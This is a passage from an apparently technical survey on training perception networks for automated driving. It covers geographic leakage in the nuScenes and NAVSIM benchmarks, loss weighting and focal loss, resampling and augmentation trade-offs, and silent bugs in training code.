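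These scores alone do not prove memorisation, because the new test scenes might be harder. A second experiment by Lilja and colleagues makes that unlikely to be the main explanation. They trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames by adding the frames between the usual samples, which show the same streets. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points when the test streets were new. The extra frames therefore helped the network memorise streets much more than they helped it map unfamiliar ones.

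The loss was smaller on Argoverse 2, which covers 17 square kilometres in six cities, than on nuScenes, which covers about 5 in two. When Lilja and colleagues tested the networks in cities absent from training, MapTRv2's average score fell further, to 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

Leakage can also mislead developers about which design is better. On the original nuScenes split, training MapTRv2 to also estimate depth had raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8. Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain from this when the nuScenes training and test data came from separate places, and no gain at all in Argoverse 2. The ranking of the complete networks stayed largely the same, though.

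Some newer mapping work, such as *D2HDMap* (2026) and *MapLightning* (2026), uses geographically separate splits. *DAMap* still uses the original one.

### The same problem in driving scores

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, looked for the same effect in NAVSIMv1. This is a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, in which a network turns sensor data directly into a planned path. The benchmark gives the network one recorded moment and simulates its plan for four seconds, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce it to zero.

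In the original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues drew a new split that assigns whole regions of each city to training, validation or testing, which lowers that share to 0.2%. All four cities (Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore) still appear in every set.

They then trained each of four models twice, once on each split, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the original-split version, unlike the new-split version, had often trained on other drives through the same places. The last two columns of the table separate the scenes by whether one of the original training drives had passed within five metres in the same direction.

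| Model | Sensors | Score, original split | Score, new split | Loss | Loss at places driven in training (6,769 scenes) | Loss elsewhere (1,172 scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras, LiDAR | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | None | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

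Ego-MLP plans only from the vehicle's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place. It lost 1.5 points, which is a rough estimate of the effect of the two training sets' different composition alone. The models that use sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points.

The advantage of the models trained on the original training set came almost entirely from places where a training drive had passed, and it disappeared when the nearest such drive was more than five metres away. If the original set were simply better, these models would also have done better in places that neither version had encountered. The advantage also appeared within individual cities, so the changed mix of cities does not explain it. It held for every pairing of repeated training runs of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser.

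One exception is that Latent TransFuser did better with the new split in places that neither version had trained on. This gain came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, possibly because the new training set contains more scenes from there.

Most of the loss came from scenes that scored zero, whose share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive. Some of these zeros came from small errors. In one Pittsburgh scene, both models trained on the new split planned a path a few decimetres too far left, left the drivable area and scored zero instead of 98. About half of DrivoR's loss came from leaving the road by less than half a metre. The size of the loss depends partly on how heavily the benchmark penalizes small errors.

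### Roads that no camera can see

The driving score measures the planned path, so a lower score alone does not show that perception got worse. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also output a map of the car's surroundings, which Poh and colleagues compared with the true map. About 65% of the map area was outside the camera images or hidden behind something. The table shows how well the predicted road area matched the true one, measured by intersection over union.

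| Model and training split | Visible road | Road not visible |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, original | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| DiffusionDrive, new | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Latent TransFuser, original | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Latent TransFuser, new | 0.54 | 0.40 |

DiffusionDrive trained on the original split drew hidden road almost as accurately as visible road, and hidden lane centre lines slightly more accurately than visible ones. A network can reasonably predict some hidden road, since roads usually continue, but the most plausible source of this accuracy is training drives through the same place. Both models use only input from the current moment, so they cannot use earlier views of the hidden parts from a few seconds before.

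In one scene, the ground-truth map omitted a drivable area that was visible in the camera images. Models trained on the original split also omitted it, while those trained on the new split predicted it. Overlap can also hide label errors, because a network that has memorised an incorrect map is scored as correct when it reproduces that map.

The models can memorise places without map labels. When Poh and colleagues removed the map task from training, the gap between the two splits stayed at 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and grew to 5.8 for Latent TransFuser. DrivoR, which never had a map task, also lost points.

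Poh and colleagues also tested SparseDrive, which detects objects, draws a map and plans a path, on the nuScenes split from Lilja and colleagues. Its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Its object detection mAP fell from 41.8 to 32.8, so shared places may also inflate detection scores, though much less than mapping scores. This comparison is weaker than the one on NAVSIMv1 because the two versions of SparseDrive were tested on different scenes.

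### A test that found no loss

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), however, concluded in *Driving on Memory* that memorised locations are unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's high scores. When they removed every Pittsburgh scene from the model's training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIMv2, the successor benchmark, rose from 39.0 to 42.7. Removing two towns from the training data of a simulator benchmark didn't lower the score on that benchmark either.

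Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on NAVSIMv1's recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so some of the loss has causes other than place recognition.

The main difference is that NAVSIMv2 tests a model first on a recorded scene and then on artificial images of the same surroundings, rendered from positions beside the recorded path. A remembered path is probably less useful in the rendered scenes, and the images may look different enough to make a place harder to recognise. But the recorded scenes also count towards the NAVSIMv2 score. On those alone, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points and Latent TransFuser 15.9 when Pittsburgh was missing from training, so rendering may not explain the whole disagreement.

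The two experiments also used different models. DrivoR may rely less on memorised places, although in the comparison of the two splits it lost 9.1 points at the Pittsburgh places the original training drives passed. Chance may also have contributed, because the NAVSIMv2 test has only 174 recorded scenes from Pittsburgh, and the 95% interval for DiffusionDrive's loss on them ran from 12.0 to 28.9 points. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without Pittsburgh data and testing both versions on the recorded and the rendered scenes.

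Löwens and colleagues also showed how much knowledge of a place helps in NAVSIMv1. They replaced DrivoR's current camera images with stored data from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres. The model scored 93.7 with its cameras, 91.1 with only the stored data, and 72.9 with neither. With only the stored data, it could not observe current traffic but lost only 2.6 points, partly because the vehicle's recorded motion already indicated whether the human driver was braking. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of perception, even when the test places are new.

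### Dividing the data soundly

Whether a shared place counts as leakage depends on where the vehicle will drive. For a robotaxi that stays in one mapped district, new drives through familiar streets are a realistic test. Even there, a network that has memorised a junction may draw the old layout after roadworks, and a test on unchanged streets would not reveal it. Developers can report separate scores for familiar and new places. If they want to claim that a network works in new places, they need a split like the following:

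1. Keep all the frames from one drive together, from every camera. If a drive crosses into a region that belongs to another set, cut it at the border.
2. Draw regions on a map and assign each one to a single set. Both directions of a road belong in the same region, because the images differ but the layout does not.
3. Search for near-duplicates between the sets, in case positions are missing or wrong.
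4. Compare the sets by city, road type, weather, time of day, object class and driving situation, and redraw the regions if they differ too much.
5. Lock the test set before training begins.

For the third step, Babu and colleagues used perceptual hashing, which turns each image into a short string of bits, with similar images getting similar strings. Two images usually count as similar if their strings differ by 10 bits or fewer. Among the roughly eight million pairs of training and test images in Cirrus, the smallest difference was 4 bits, which occurred twice. The researchers took this as a sign that their split by recording was clean. They also reported previously unknown leakage in KITTI. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) used the same method on a public collection of aerial images and found matches in the training set for 93%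 of the test images.

Hashing often fails to match images of the same junction taken from different lanes or in different light. Comparing feature vectors from a large pretrained network catches more of these cases, but it can also flag images of different stretches of motorway that look alike. The specialists Babu and colleagues interviewed therefore also group images by GPS position.

They did not all agree on how similar training and test images can be before the overlap counts as leakage. One counted images with the same weather or time of day as leakage. Applied strictly, that rule would limit the test set to conditions the network never trained on, and the score would then measure how well the network copes with a domain mismatch.

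Splitting the data by location changes the mix of cities in each set. In the new NAVSIMv1 split, Las Vegas makes up 55.6% of the test scenes instead of 33.5%, and Boston 14.8% instead of 30.7%. The training set has about 50% more scenes from Singapore, the only one of the four cities with left-hand traffic. When Poh and colleagues scored each model on the test set from the split it was trained on, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points with the new split, and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. Comparing only those scores would miss most of the effect of the new split, so both versions of a model need to be tested on the same scenes, which neither has trained on.

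Some imbalance is unavoidable. If a city has only one tunnel, either the training set or the test set will lack it. Lilja and colleagues drew their regions by hand to keep similar shares of residential, commercial and industrial areas in each set, and to preserve the mix of weather, times of day and road features. Small regions make this balance easier but create more borders where scenes from different sets lie close together. When the researchers removed the scenes closest to the borders, their results barely changed.

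Locking the test set means nobody trains on it, moves images out of it or uses its score to choose between versions. One specialist told Babu and colleagues that the test set should come from completely different locations than the training data, and others wanted an automatic similarity check before new images enter a dataset. Such checks matter most for developers who keep retraining on recordings from vehicles in service. Those vehicles will eventually drive through the test regions, so the developer must exclude recordings made there from every later training set, including the data used to train automatic labellers.

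## Loss functions, sampling and augmentation

A developer can record the right scenes, label them correctly, keep the test set separate and still train a network that misses pedestrians. The network's performance also depends on how the loss function scores mistakes, how often each example appears in training, how the developer alters the examples and when training stops. Most of these choices improve some results and worsen others, and an average score may not show the decline.

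### What a mistake costs

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability $p_y$ that the network assigns to the correct class. If $p_y=0.05$, the loss is $-\log 0.05=3.0$, whether the network has mistaken a person for road or a bus for a truck.

To include harm, a developer can add the expected cost of a wrong answer:

$$\ell=-\log p_y+\sum_{c\neq y}C_{y,c}\,p_c$$

Here $C_{y,c}$ is the penalty for predicting class $c$ when the correct class is $y$. With a penalty of 10 for mistaking a person for road and 0.1 for mistaking a bus for a truck, the two losses become 12.5 and 3.1. These penalties cannot be measured, so somebody has to judge how many unnecessary stops to accept for each additional pedestrian detected.

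A simpler version multiplies the loss on each class by a weight, which also changes what the scores mean. If shapes of a certain kind are pedestrians with probability $q$ and signposts otherwise, and each pedestrian counts $w$ times, the score settles at

$$s=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

If the loss function weights pedestrian examples 10 times as heavily as other examples, shapes that are pedestrians only 10% of the time score 0.53 and pass a threshold of 0.5. The vehicle then misses fewer pedestrians but brakes unnecessarily for signposts more often.

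### Focal loss

Almost all the regions that a detector examines are background, and most of them are easy. Focal loss reduces the influence of easy examples:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p)=-\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, $\alpha$ is a constant weight, and $\gamma$ controls how much the loss down-weights easy examples. The table uses $\gamma=2$ and leaves out $\alpha$.

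| Probability of correct answer | Focal factor | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (easy) | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 (hard) | 0.81 | 2.303 | 1.865 |

If an image has 10,000 easy background regions and one wheelchair user whom the network barely recognises, the wheelchair user contributes 0.2% of the total cross-entropy but 15% of the total focal loss. Focal loss therefore helps with rare objects, which are often hard to classify because the network has trained on few examples of them.

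A wrong label also looks like a hard example. If an annotator misses an obvious pedestrian that the model scores at 0.9, the label "background" has a probability of only 0.1, so focal loss weights the example by 0.81. If one in 100 similar pedestrians is mislabelled this way, that label accounts for 18% of the group's cross-entropy and 95% of its focal loss. With unlimited data, the model's score for the group would settle at 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.85 under focal loss.

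Focal loss distorts confidence scores even when every label is correct. Shapes that are pedestrians 90% of the time get a score of 0.69 instead of 0.9, so a threshold of 0.7 would discard them. Average precision (AP) would not change, because the order of the scores stays the same.

Networks trained on limited data often become overconfident, and focal loss can bring their confidence scores closer to their actual accuracy. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports better calibration with focal loss than with cross-entropy on a variety of classification datasets. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) attributes this to focal loss also favouring less certain predictions. But *AdaFocal* (2022) compared several focal loss exponents on a set of small photographs and found that none worked best at all confidence levels. Developers therefore have to check a detector's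 confidence scores after training, whichever loss they use.

### Weighting pedestrians by danger

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, gave each pedestrian a danger value $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Two thirds of this value depends on how soon a collision could happen if the vehicle and the pedestrian both moved in the worst possible way, and one third depends on the distance between them. They replaced the exponent $\gamma=2$ with $2-\kappa$.

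For a pedestrian in the greatest danger, the focal factor rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, at a score of 0.9, but by only about 11%, from 0.81 to 0.9, at a score of 0.1. The method therefore gives the largest relative increase in weight to endangered people whom the network already recognises.

The researchers trained two camera detectors with each loss and tested them on nuScenes. They counted pedestrians within 20 metres as critical if a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds.

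| Detector and loss | Recall, critical | Recall, non-critical | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, exponent 2 | 88.1% | 44.1% | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet, exponent 1 for all | 89.9% | 41.1% | 83.0% |
| RetinaNet, adjusted for danger | 90.6% | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| FCOS, exponent 2 | 91.8% | 64.9% | 31.6% |
| FCOS, exponent 1 for all | 83.0% | 53.5% | 32.0% |
| FCOS, adjusted for danger | 95.0% | 64.4% | 32.2% |

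The danger-adjusted loss improved critical recall in both detectors and lowered non-critical recall by less than one point. However, the test set contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so the gains amount to four and five more pedestrians detected. FCOS also lost 2.1 points of AP on the largest boxes, which tend to show people close to the camera. Using distance alone to measure danger gave FCOS the same critical recall but reduced its precision to 29.1%.

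A safety term can also reward the wrong behaviour if used alone. *USC* (2022) uses a term that measures how much of the real object a predicted box covers. A box as large as the whole street would score perfectly, so the method combines this term with an ordinary loss for box accuracy.

### Showing rare classes more often

A developer can repeat frames that contain rare classes instead of changing the loss. *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) drew 12,810 frames for each of the ten nuScenes classes, with repeats. This expanded the training set from 28,130 to 128,100 frames and raised mAP from 37.7 to 42.6.

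Resampling left the classes far from balanced, because a frame with a bicycle usually contains cars too. The number of labelled cars per bicycle fell only from 44 to 34. Each pass through the data also became about 4.5 times as long, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The paper reports no separate results for each class for this step, so it is unknown whether it worsened performance on common classes.

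A newer experiment controls for this. Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues (2026), in *GA-EIRFS*, kept the detector, training schedule and random starting values the same and changed only how often each frame appears. They give each class $c$ a weight

$$r_c=e^{\alpha q_c(1+\beta G_c)}$$

where $q_c$ is higher for rarer classes and $G_c$, between 0 and 1, is higher for classes that LiDAR captures poorly. A bicycle in nuScenes has 17 laser points on average, while a trailer, also rare, has 240. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, the weights are 5.6 for bicycles, 2.6 for trailers and 1.5 for cars. Each frame gets the highest weight of any class in it.

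In four comparisons, with two detectors and two starting values, the method raised mAP by 0.4 to 1.3 points. In one of them, AP for bicycles rose from 30.6 to 35.9. Results for cars and pedestrians, the most common classes, did not get worse in any of the four. Results for trailers improved in two and got worse in two.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gain to the geometry term because, in two shorter runs without it, the detector scored exactly the same as with ordinary sampling (53.03 and 53.61). However, the frequency weights alone should have changed which frames the detector trained on, so identical scores in both runs may mean that those weights never took effect.

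Resampling can also lead to overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that do not apply to new ones. If images of six wheelchair users each appear ten times per pass for 20 passes, the network processes each street background 200 times and can learn to recognise the backgrounds instead of the wheelchairs. On KITTI, where only 514 frames contained cyclists, resampling changed cyclist AP by between −2.7 and +1.8 points across three runs, with an average of −0.2. Ahmed and colleagues think the heavy repetition of so few frames contributed to this result.

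Resampling also raises confidence scores in much the same way as a class weight does. If resampling makes pedestrians, but not the signposts that resemble them, appear ten times as often in training, the formula for $s$ applies with $w=10$.

### Mirrored images

Augmentation adds altered copies of training examples to make a network less sensitive to differences that should not matter. It works only if the label still fits the altered copy. Mirroring an image of a pedestrian keeps the label correct, but mirroring a "no left turn" sign makes it look like a "no right turn" sign, so the original label is wrong.

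In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) added sign images flipped horizontally, vertically or both ways to the training data of several simple classifiers. Recognition got worse by 6.78%, and they suggest that the signs' asymmetry was the main reason. The test does not isolate the effect of horizontal flipping. *CeyMo* (2021), a road-marking dataset, uses mirroring more carefully to produce extra examples of rare arrows. It gives the mirrored arrows correct new labels and excludes images with bus-lane, cycle-lane or "slow" markings.

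Mirroring a whole scene also moves traffic to the other side of the road. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on mirrored American images prepares a network for Australian roads. The networks predicted steering angles directly from images, so the results apply only indirectly to perception. On Australian highways, a network trained on mirrored images did worse than one trained on the originals. Its mean squared error was 930, equivalent to a typical error of about 30 degrees.

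The researchers blame mirrored signs and other reversed features. Another possible cause is that the images were mirrored but the steering angles were not. This fits the network's tendency to steer opposite to the correct direction, but the network trained on the original images showed a weaker form of the same tendency.

### Objects pasted into LiDAR scenes

Developers of LiDAR detectors often cut labelled objects out of some scenes and paste them into others. The usual method keeps each object's original position relative to the sensor and removes the object only if it collides with another labelled one. As *Real3D-Aug* (2022) points out, the method does not check whether the sensor could have detected the object there. A pasted cyclist may have a full set of laser points despite being behind a solid wall. It may also float above a sloping road or appear on an expressway.

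Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Aug*, measured the effect with the detector CenterPoint on nuScenes.

| Training scenes | mAP |
|---|---|
| No pasted objects | 59.4 |
| Usual pasting | 59.5 |
| Usual pasting, three times as many objects | 56.8 |
| Realistic placement | 61.1 |
| Realistic placement, reduced late in training | 64.1 |

With the usual method of pasting objects into training scenes, the detector found more bicycles but also reported more that were not there. Pasting had raised the ratio of bicycles to background 19-fold, so the network trained on streets with far too many bicycles. For the best result, the researchers placed objects on the ground at a plausible distance and angle. In the last quarter of training, they gradually stopped adding classes absent from the original scene and also pasted fewer objects.

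To check realism, they also tested a detector trained only on real scenes on validation scenes with pasted objects. It kept 74% of its normal score with the usual pasting and 93% with their method, which suggests that scenes made with the usual pasting look quite different from real ones.

On the much smaller KITTI dataset, even the usual method raised the SECOND detector's cyclist AP from 56.5 to 65.3, and realistic placement raised it further to 68.2. When real examples are scarce, the benefit of added variety seems to outweigh the harm from impossible scenes.

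Tests with generated objects in camera images show a similar trade-off. *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (Petersen, Abati et al., 2025) compared adding objects at random positions with adding them where the road and distances made them plausible. At low resolution, random positions raised mAP by 0.4 points but lowered AP for trailers from 17.2 to 15.8, while plausible positions raised mAP by 1.4 points and AP for trailers to 18.6. At full resolution and with three times as many training passes, random positions no longer harmed trailer detection, but plausible positions still did better.

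Some unrealistic details are harmless. In *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection* (2025), rotating the added objects randomly left mAP unchanged and improved the detector's estimates of which way objects face. A detector should recognise unusual but possible cases, such as a car parked across the road.

### Simulated weather

Simulated fog removes distant laser points and adds false ones near the sensor. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) reports that training on this simulated data significantly improved detection in real fog. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports similar gains in real snow.

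Strong fog simulation can also make a detector worse in clear weather. A car keeps its label even if the simulated fog leaves only three of its laser points. Suppose 60% of three-point clusters are cars in foggy scenes, but only 5% in clear scenes, where most are posts or bushes. If half of the clusters come from each kind of scene and the network cannot distinguish foggy scenes from clear ones, it gives every cluster a score of about 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3, it then reports bushes as cars on clear days. Networks can usually recognise fog from the rest of the scene, which limits this effect. Removing the labels of objects that the simulation has made invisible limits it further.

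A simulation may also reproduce only part of the weather's real effect. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) notes that snow simulations mainly add falling snow and leave out the snow that settles on cars and roadsides and changes their shapes. Developers therefore need separate results for real bad weather and for clear scenes. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), which simulates rain, snow and fog, reports detection results for clear and rainy scenes in Waymo's data.

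Adding new scenes to training data can help more than adding weather effects to existing images. When Temel and colleagues added copies of existing sign images with simulated rain, blur and other disturbances, average accuracy under such conditions fell by 0.45%. Adding the same number of disturbed images from a simulator, which showed many more views of the signs, raised it by 0.2 to 2.9%, depending on the classifier.

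### When to stop training

A network underfits if training stops while it could still learn more patterns from the data. It can underfit a rare class even if training stops long after the average loss has levelled off. In a simple model, each class has its own parameter, and each training step reduces the error in that parameter by a fraction equal to the class's share of the data.

| Training steps | Error left, class with 90% of the data | Error left, class with 0.1% |
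|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost none | 99% |
| 1,000 | None | 37% |
| 3,000 | None | 5% |

A developer who stops training when the average loss looks flat would leave the rare class almost untrained. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, would speed up learning of the rare class, but in this model a rate more than 2.2 times as high would make the common class's error grow at every step. Real networks share most parameters between classes, and many training algorithms adjust the step size for each parameter, so the difference between the classes is usually smaller.

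Training for too long causes overfitting, where the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise. A rare class with few, often repeated examples may reach this point before the others. The developer therefore needs to track validation results for each important class and slice, and may have to compromise between them.

Training length can matter as much as the method under study. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, training the ordinary CenterPoint detector for 20 passes instead of 12 raised its mAP by about two points, twice the average gain from resampling. A method that seems to help after a short training run may therefore only speed up learning.

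### Starting from another network

Developers often start with a network already trained on other data (pretraining) and then train it further on their own (fine-tuning). Lyssenko and colleagues, for example, pretrained their detectors on another set of driving images and then needed only about four passes through nuScenes with the new loss.

Data that produces a poor network on its own can still be useful for pretraining. In Mehraban and colleagues' study, the steering network trained on mirrored American images was the worst, but it became the best after fine-tuning on 30,000 Australian frames, with a mean squared error of 3.5. However, highways are mostly straight, so a network can get a low error by steering very little. When the correct angle increased by one degree, this network's output increased by only 0.44 degrees on average, though that was more than the 0.22 degrees for the network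 pretrained on unmirrored images.

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also weaken what the network learned before. If the new data contain no night scenes, the loss does not penalise worse performance at night. The developer has to test the network on conditions missing from the new data, both before and after fine-tuning.

### Tasks that compete

Driving systems often use one network with shared parameters to detect objects, find lanes and read signs, because running three networks would take more computing time. Training minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, but changing a shared parameter can lower one task's loss and raise another's. Suppose that raising a parameter slightly would lower the lane loss by 4 units and raise the pedestrian loss by 1. With equal weights, training raises the parameter, and pedestrian detection gets worse. If the pedestrian loss has a weight of 5 and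 the lane loss a weight of 1, training lowers the parameter instead.

Even the choice of units can decide which loss dominates training. If a developer uses the absolute error in box position as a loss, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres makes that loss 100 times as large, so it may outweigh the others.

Object classes can compete in the same way. Zhu and colleagues found that classes with different shapes interfered with each other when they shared the final part of the network. They split the ten classes into six groups, each with its own final part (bicycles and motorcycles formed one group), and mAP rose from 42.6 to 44.9. *Resolving Class Imbalance for LiDAR-based Object Detector by Dynamic Weight Average* (2022) gives each class its own final part and balances the classes' influence on the shared parameters. These changes, together with better placement of pasted objects,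 helped rare classes most.

A developer can find out whether tasks compete by training a separate network for each task and comparing its results with the shared network's. A combined score can hide this competition because a large gain in lane detection can outweigh a small decline in pedestrian detection.

### Checking a training choice

Abrecht and colleagues argue that developers should justify each modelling decision with evidence about its possible negative effects. The usual evidence is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. The order in which components are added can affect the gain measured for each. Zhu and colleagues added resampling before grouping, which gives the detector separate final parts, so the gain they measured for grouping applies to a detector that already used resampling. They wrote that grouping contributed most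 to their final result, but in their table it added 2.2 points, compared with 5.0 for resampling.

Detector developers commonly combine focal loss, class-balanced sampling and pasted objects, according to *Toward Scalable, Flexible Scene Flow for Point Clouds* (2025). All three can increase the emphasis on the same rare classes, so their effects can compound. If resampling shows pedestrians five times as often and a class weight counts each one ten times, pedestrians count 50 times as much in training. The detector then gives a pedestrian score of about 0.5 to shapes that are pedestrians only 2% of the time.

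An ablation should also report results for each slice. With the danger-adjusted loss, for example, recall for critical pedestrians rose, although overall pedestrian AP fell by 0.1 and 0.2 points.

The developer has to check calibration separately, by collecting all the boxes with scores between, for example, 0.6 and 0.7 in held-out validation data and counting how many are correct. If only 30% are correct, the developer can fit a correction that maps the scores to the observed shares. The validation data has to contain pedestrians and other objects in the proportions expected on the road, because a resampled set would hide the distortion that resampling caused. A correction fitted to all objects together can still be wrong for children or at night, so the developer has to repeat the count for those subsets.

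## Software faults, random variation and retraining

A developer can choose a sensible loss, sampling scheme and augmentation and still get a worse network because the training code doesn't do what the developer intended. Such faults often don't stop the program. Training adjusts the parameters to whatever inputs and targets the code supplies, so the loss usually still falls and the network partly compensates for the fault. The developer gets a detector with an mAP of, say, 61 and doesn't know that correct code would have given 64. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that more than 60% of faults in deep learning programs are silent in this way.

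### Which faults developers report

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) built a catalogue of faults that later studies still use. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions about three popular software libraries, and at least two people classified each one. Only 149 described a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and developers added 226 more faults. The catalogue has 92 types of fault in five groups: the model, its inputs, training, use of graphics processors, and calls to the library. A survey asked 21 other developers about 15 categories of fault, and for 13 of these, at least half of the developers had encountered the category.

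Training was the largest group of faults, and included wrong labels, too little data, faulty loss functions and faulty preprocessing. Four times as many of these entries came from interviews as from written sources, probably because people rarely post forum questions about a network that runs but performs slightly worse than it should. The most frequent single fault was a missing preprocessing step, such as scaling the inputs.

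Newer studies show that the share of training faults depends on where researchers collect the faults. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, cite a share of 52.5% from earlier work, but training faults make up only 22% of the 668 faults they collected, mostly from a forum. They reproduced 148 of the 165 faults they tried, whereas an earlier study reproduced about 3%. Random starting values are one obstacle to reproducing faults, because the same code produces a different network each time.

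Jiang, Banna and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering*, examined 348 defects in 27 open-source projects, with a focus on computer vision. Among the defects related to reproducing a model's results, 68% were discovered only during training. Performance defects found at that stage were the hardest to repair.

### Five faults in driving perception code

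None of these studies focused on automated driving, but it is possible to work out what typical faults would do there.

Mirroring a scene from left to right should also reverse the sign of each object's heading, the angle between its direction of travel and the recording vehicle's. If the code mirrors half of the scenes but leaves the headings unchanged, cars that point 30 degrees to the left have a label of +30 degrees in the original scenes and −30 degrees in the mirrored ones. If left and right headings are equally common, a network that minimises the squared error learns to output the average, 0 degrees, and so reports turning cars as driving straight. Cars that drive straight ahead keep correct labels, and they are usually the majority. A score that matches boxes by the distance between their centres, as in nuScenes, would hardly change.

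Swapped colour channels affect only some objects. The OpenCV library loads images in the order blue, green, red, while many pretrained networks take red first. If the code doesn't convert the images, a red traffic light reaches the network as blue, while a green one stays green. If the same swap happens in training and in the vehicle, the network can learn the swapped colours but loses some of the benefit of pretraining. If it happens only in the vehicle, the network will probably still find cars and pedestrians by their shape but may fail on red lights and brake lights. One developer told Humbatova and colleagues about a related fault, in which the program read the colour channels from the wrong position in the data but still ran.

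Boxes can also keep their old coordinates when the code resizes an image. If the code shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide image to half its width, a pedestrian now at column 300 still has her box at column 600. Boxes for objects in the right half of the image fall outside it, and the software may discard them without warning. The developer notices when this happens to every image, because the detector learns so little, but if it affects only the 5% of images from a newer camera, the average score may fall only slightly and the fault looks like ordinary label error.

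A new version of the loading code can also lose the markings of "ignore" regions, where annotators did not label every object, such as KITTI's "don't care" regions. Training then treats the unlabelled objects in these regions as background, and the detector learns to give similar objects low scores. If the test code has the same fault, it counts detections of these objects as false alarms, so a detector that misses them gets a better test result.

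The most dangerous of the five faults may be preprocessing that differs between training and the vehicle, because tests normally use the training version and so miss the difference. Suppose the vehicle's software crops 20 more rows from the top of each image than the training code did, shifting everything up by 20 pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a car 30 metres away touches the road 60 pixels below the horizon. After the shift, that point is only 40 pixels below where the horizon was in the training images, a position that corresponded to 45 metres. A network that relies on this cue would overestimate the distance by half.

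### Checking the training code

The easiest check is to draw the labels on the inputs after all preprocessing and augmentation, just before they reach the network. This reveals misplaced boxes, missing "ignore" regions and, if each box has an arrow for its heading, wrong headings. It can miss swapped colour channels, because a display function that expects the same wrong order makes the image look normal. A developer can find differences between the training and vehicle software by running the same recording through both and comparing the resulting numbers.

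Another common check is to train the network on a few examples. It should be able to memorise them, so a loss that stays high suggests a fault such as a broken connection between layers. However, this check can miss wrong headings, because the network can memorise them as easily as correct ones.

Gwardys (2026) measured how many silent faults such checks catch by inserting up to 17 kinds of fault into 191 networks that he had not used to develop his tool, torchtest2. The tool runs 18 checks on a single batch of data. One replaces the first example with a copy of the second and confirms that the outputs for the other examples stay the same. Another looks for inputs that do not affect the output, which could reveal that a network never uses one of its cameras. A third compares the initial loss with the value for random guessing, which is $\ln 10=2.3$ for ten classes.

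| Check | Inserted faults detected | Healthy networks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitoring loss, gradients and weights for 100 steps | 48% | 13% |
| An older tool, torchtest | 40% | 24% |
| Fitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| One training step without a crash | 0% | 0% |

A fault counted as detected only if the healthy version of the same network had raised no alarm. Even so, the 78% figure is weak evidence about faults in real projects, because the tool's checks target the same kinds of fault that Gwardys inserted. Only three of 28 reproduced faults from a forum were of a kind that testing the network before training could find. Many of the others were in the data pipeline, the metrics or the settings, or caused a crash. Such a test would also miss most of the five driving faults, because in those the network itself is sound and only its inputs or labels are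 wrong.

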